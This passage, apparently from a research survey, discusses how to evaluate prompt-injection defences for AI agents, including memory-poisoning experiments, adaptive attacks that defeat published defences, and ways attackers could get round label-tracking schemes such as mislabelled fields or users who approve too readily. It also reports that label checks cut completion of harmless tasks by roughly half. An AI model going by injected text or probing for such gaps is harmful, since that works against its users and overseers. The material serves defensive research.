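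The agent faced each of those 47 combinations three times per model, and with two of the three models it resisted all 141 attacks. Because the 141 runs repeat only 47 combinations, the 95% confidence interval for the true resistance rate is 92.4% to 100%.

A cautious model can resist attacks even without a defence, which makes it hard to tell whether a defence works. With no defence in place, all six of Ouyang and Hou's AgentDojo banking attacks succeeded against their deliberately gullible agent, but only one succeeded in the ordinary setup. Testing a defence only in the ordinary setup could therefore have shown it preventing at most one attack.

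Missing output can also be mistaken for a successful defense. In Motwani's memory experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 returned an empty reply to 20 of the planted documents. The program recorded that the model had saved nothing, but not why the reply was empty, so the model may not have rejected the text.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed set of attacks gives only a lower bound on how often attackers could succeed, because a real attacker can study the defence and keep changing the text until something works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 defences based on prompts, training, detectors or hidden checks. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

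Rewording an attack may get it past a detector but doesn't change its label. An attacker adapting to a label-based defence would therefore look for other weaknesses, such as a field with the wrong label, a harmful action that the policy allows, or a user who approves requests too readily. Some designs also use a model to estimate influence (an option in MemLineage), and wording can affect its estimates. Ouyang and Hou assume an attacker who knows the whole design, but tested it with fixed attack texts and left adaptive ones to future work.

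Testers can make results depend less on an injection's wording by assuming that the injection has already worked, as in the Flowsh tests. Stricter scoring also helps. On WASP, Kolluri and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent from the user's task, even if the attacker didn't achieve their goal.

### Signs of failed tracking

Text can return in a later session without its label, which can happen with notes saved by an agent that uses FIDES. AgentDojo can't be used to test for this because it resets the agent between tasks. *SPA* therefore introduces AgentDojo-MQ, which turns the tasks into series of requests where later ones reuse earlier results. The agent in *SPA* stores each result with its label and shows the planner only a description of the result. With label checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. When a later request needed a stored result that was available,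 the agent retrieved it 89.9% of the time, compared with 95.4% without the checks.

The test also has to include several rewritings, since an untrusted label in MemLineage can survive the first and be gone by the fifth.

Another sign is that the agent asks again for a detail the user has already given. This happened in Motwani's experiment when merging notes made the user's statements untrusted. A merged note also took the earlier expiry date, so the user's statement could disappear from memory.

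The easiest way to see which harmless tasks label checks block is to run a test without attacks twice, once with the checks and once without. In *SPA*, the agent completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without the checks and 29.0% with them. On AgentDojo-MQ it completed 62.5% without them and 35.3% with them. The rates fell mainly because the checks rejected plans that used outside data in a consequential action. Some such refusals are correct, for example when a task requires the agent to obey instructions in an untrusted file, but others are avoidable. In one of Costa and colleagues' Slack tasks, GPT-4o made its context untrusted by fetching the full list of channels, even though the user had already named the channel.
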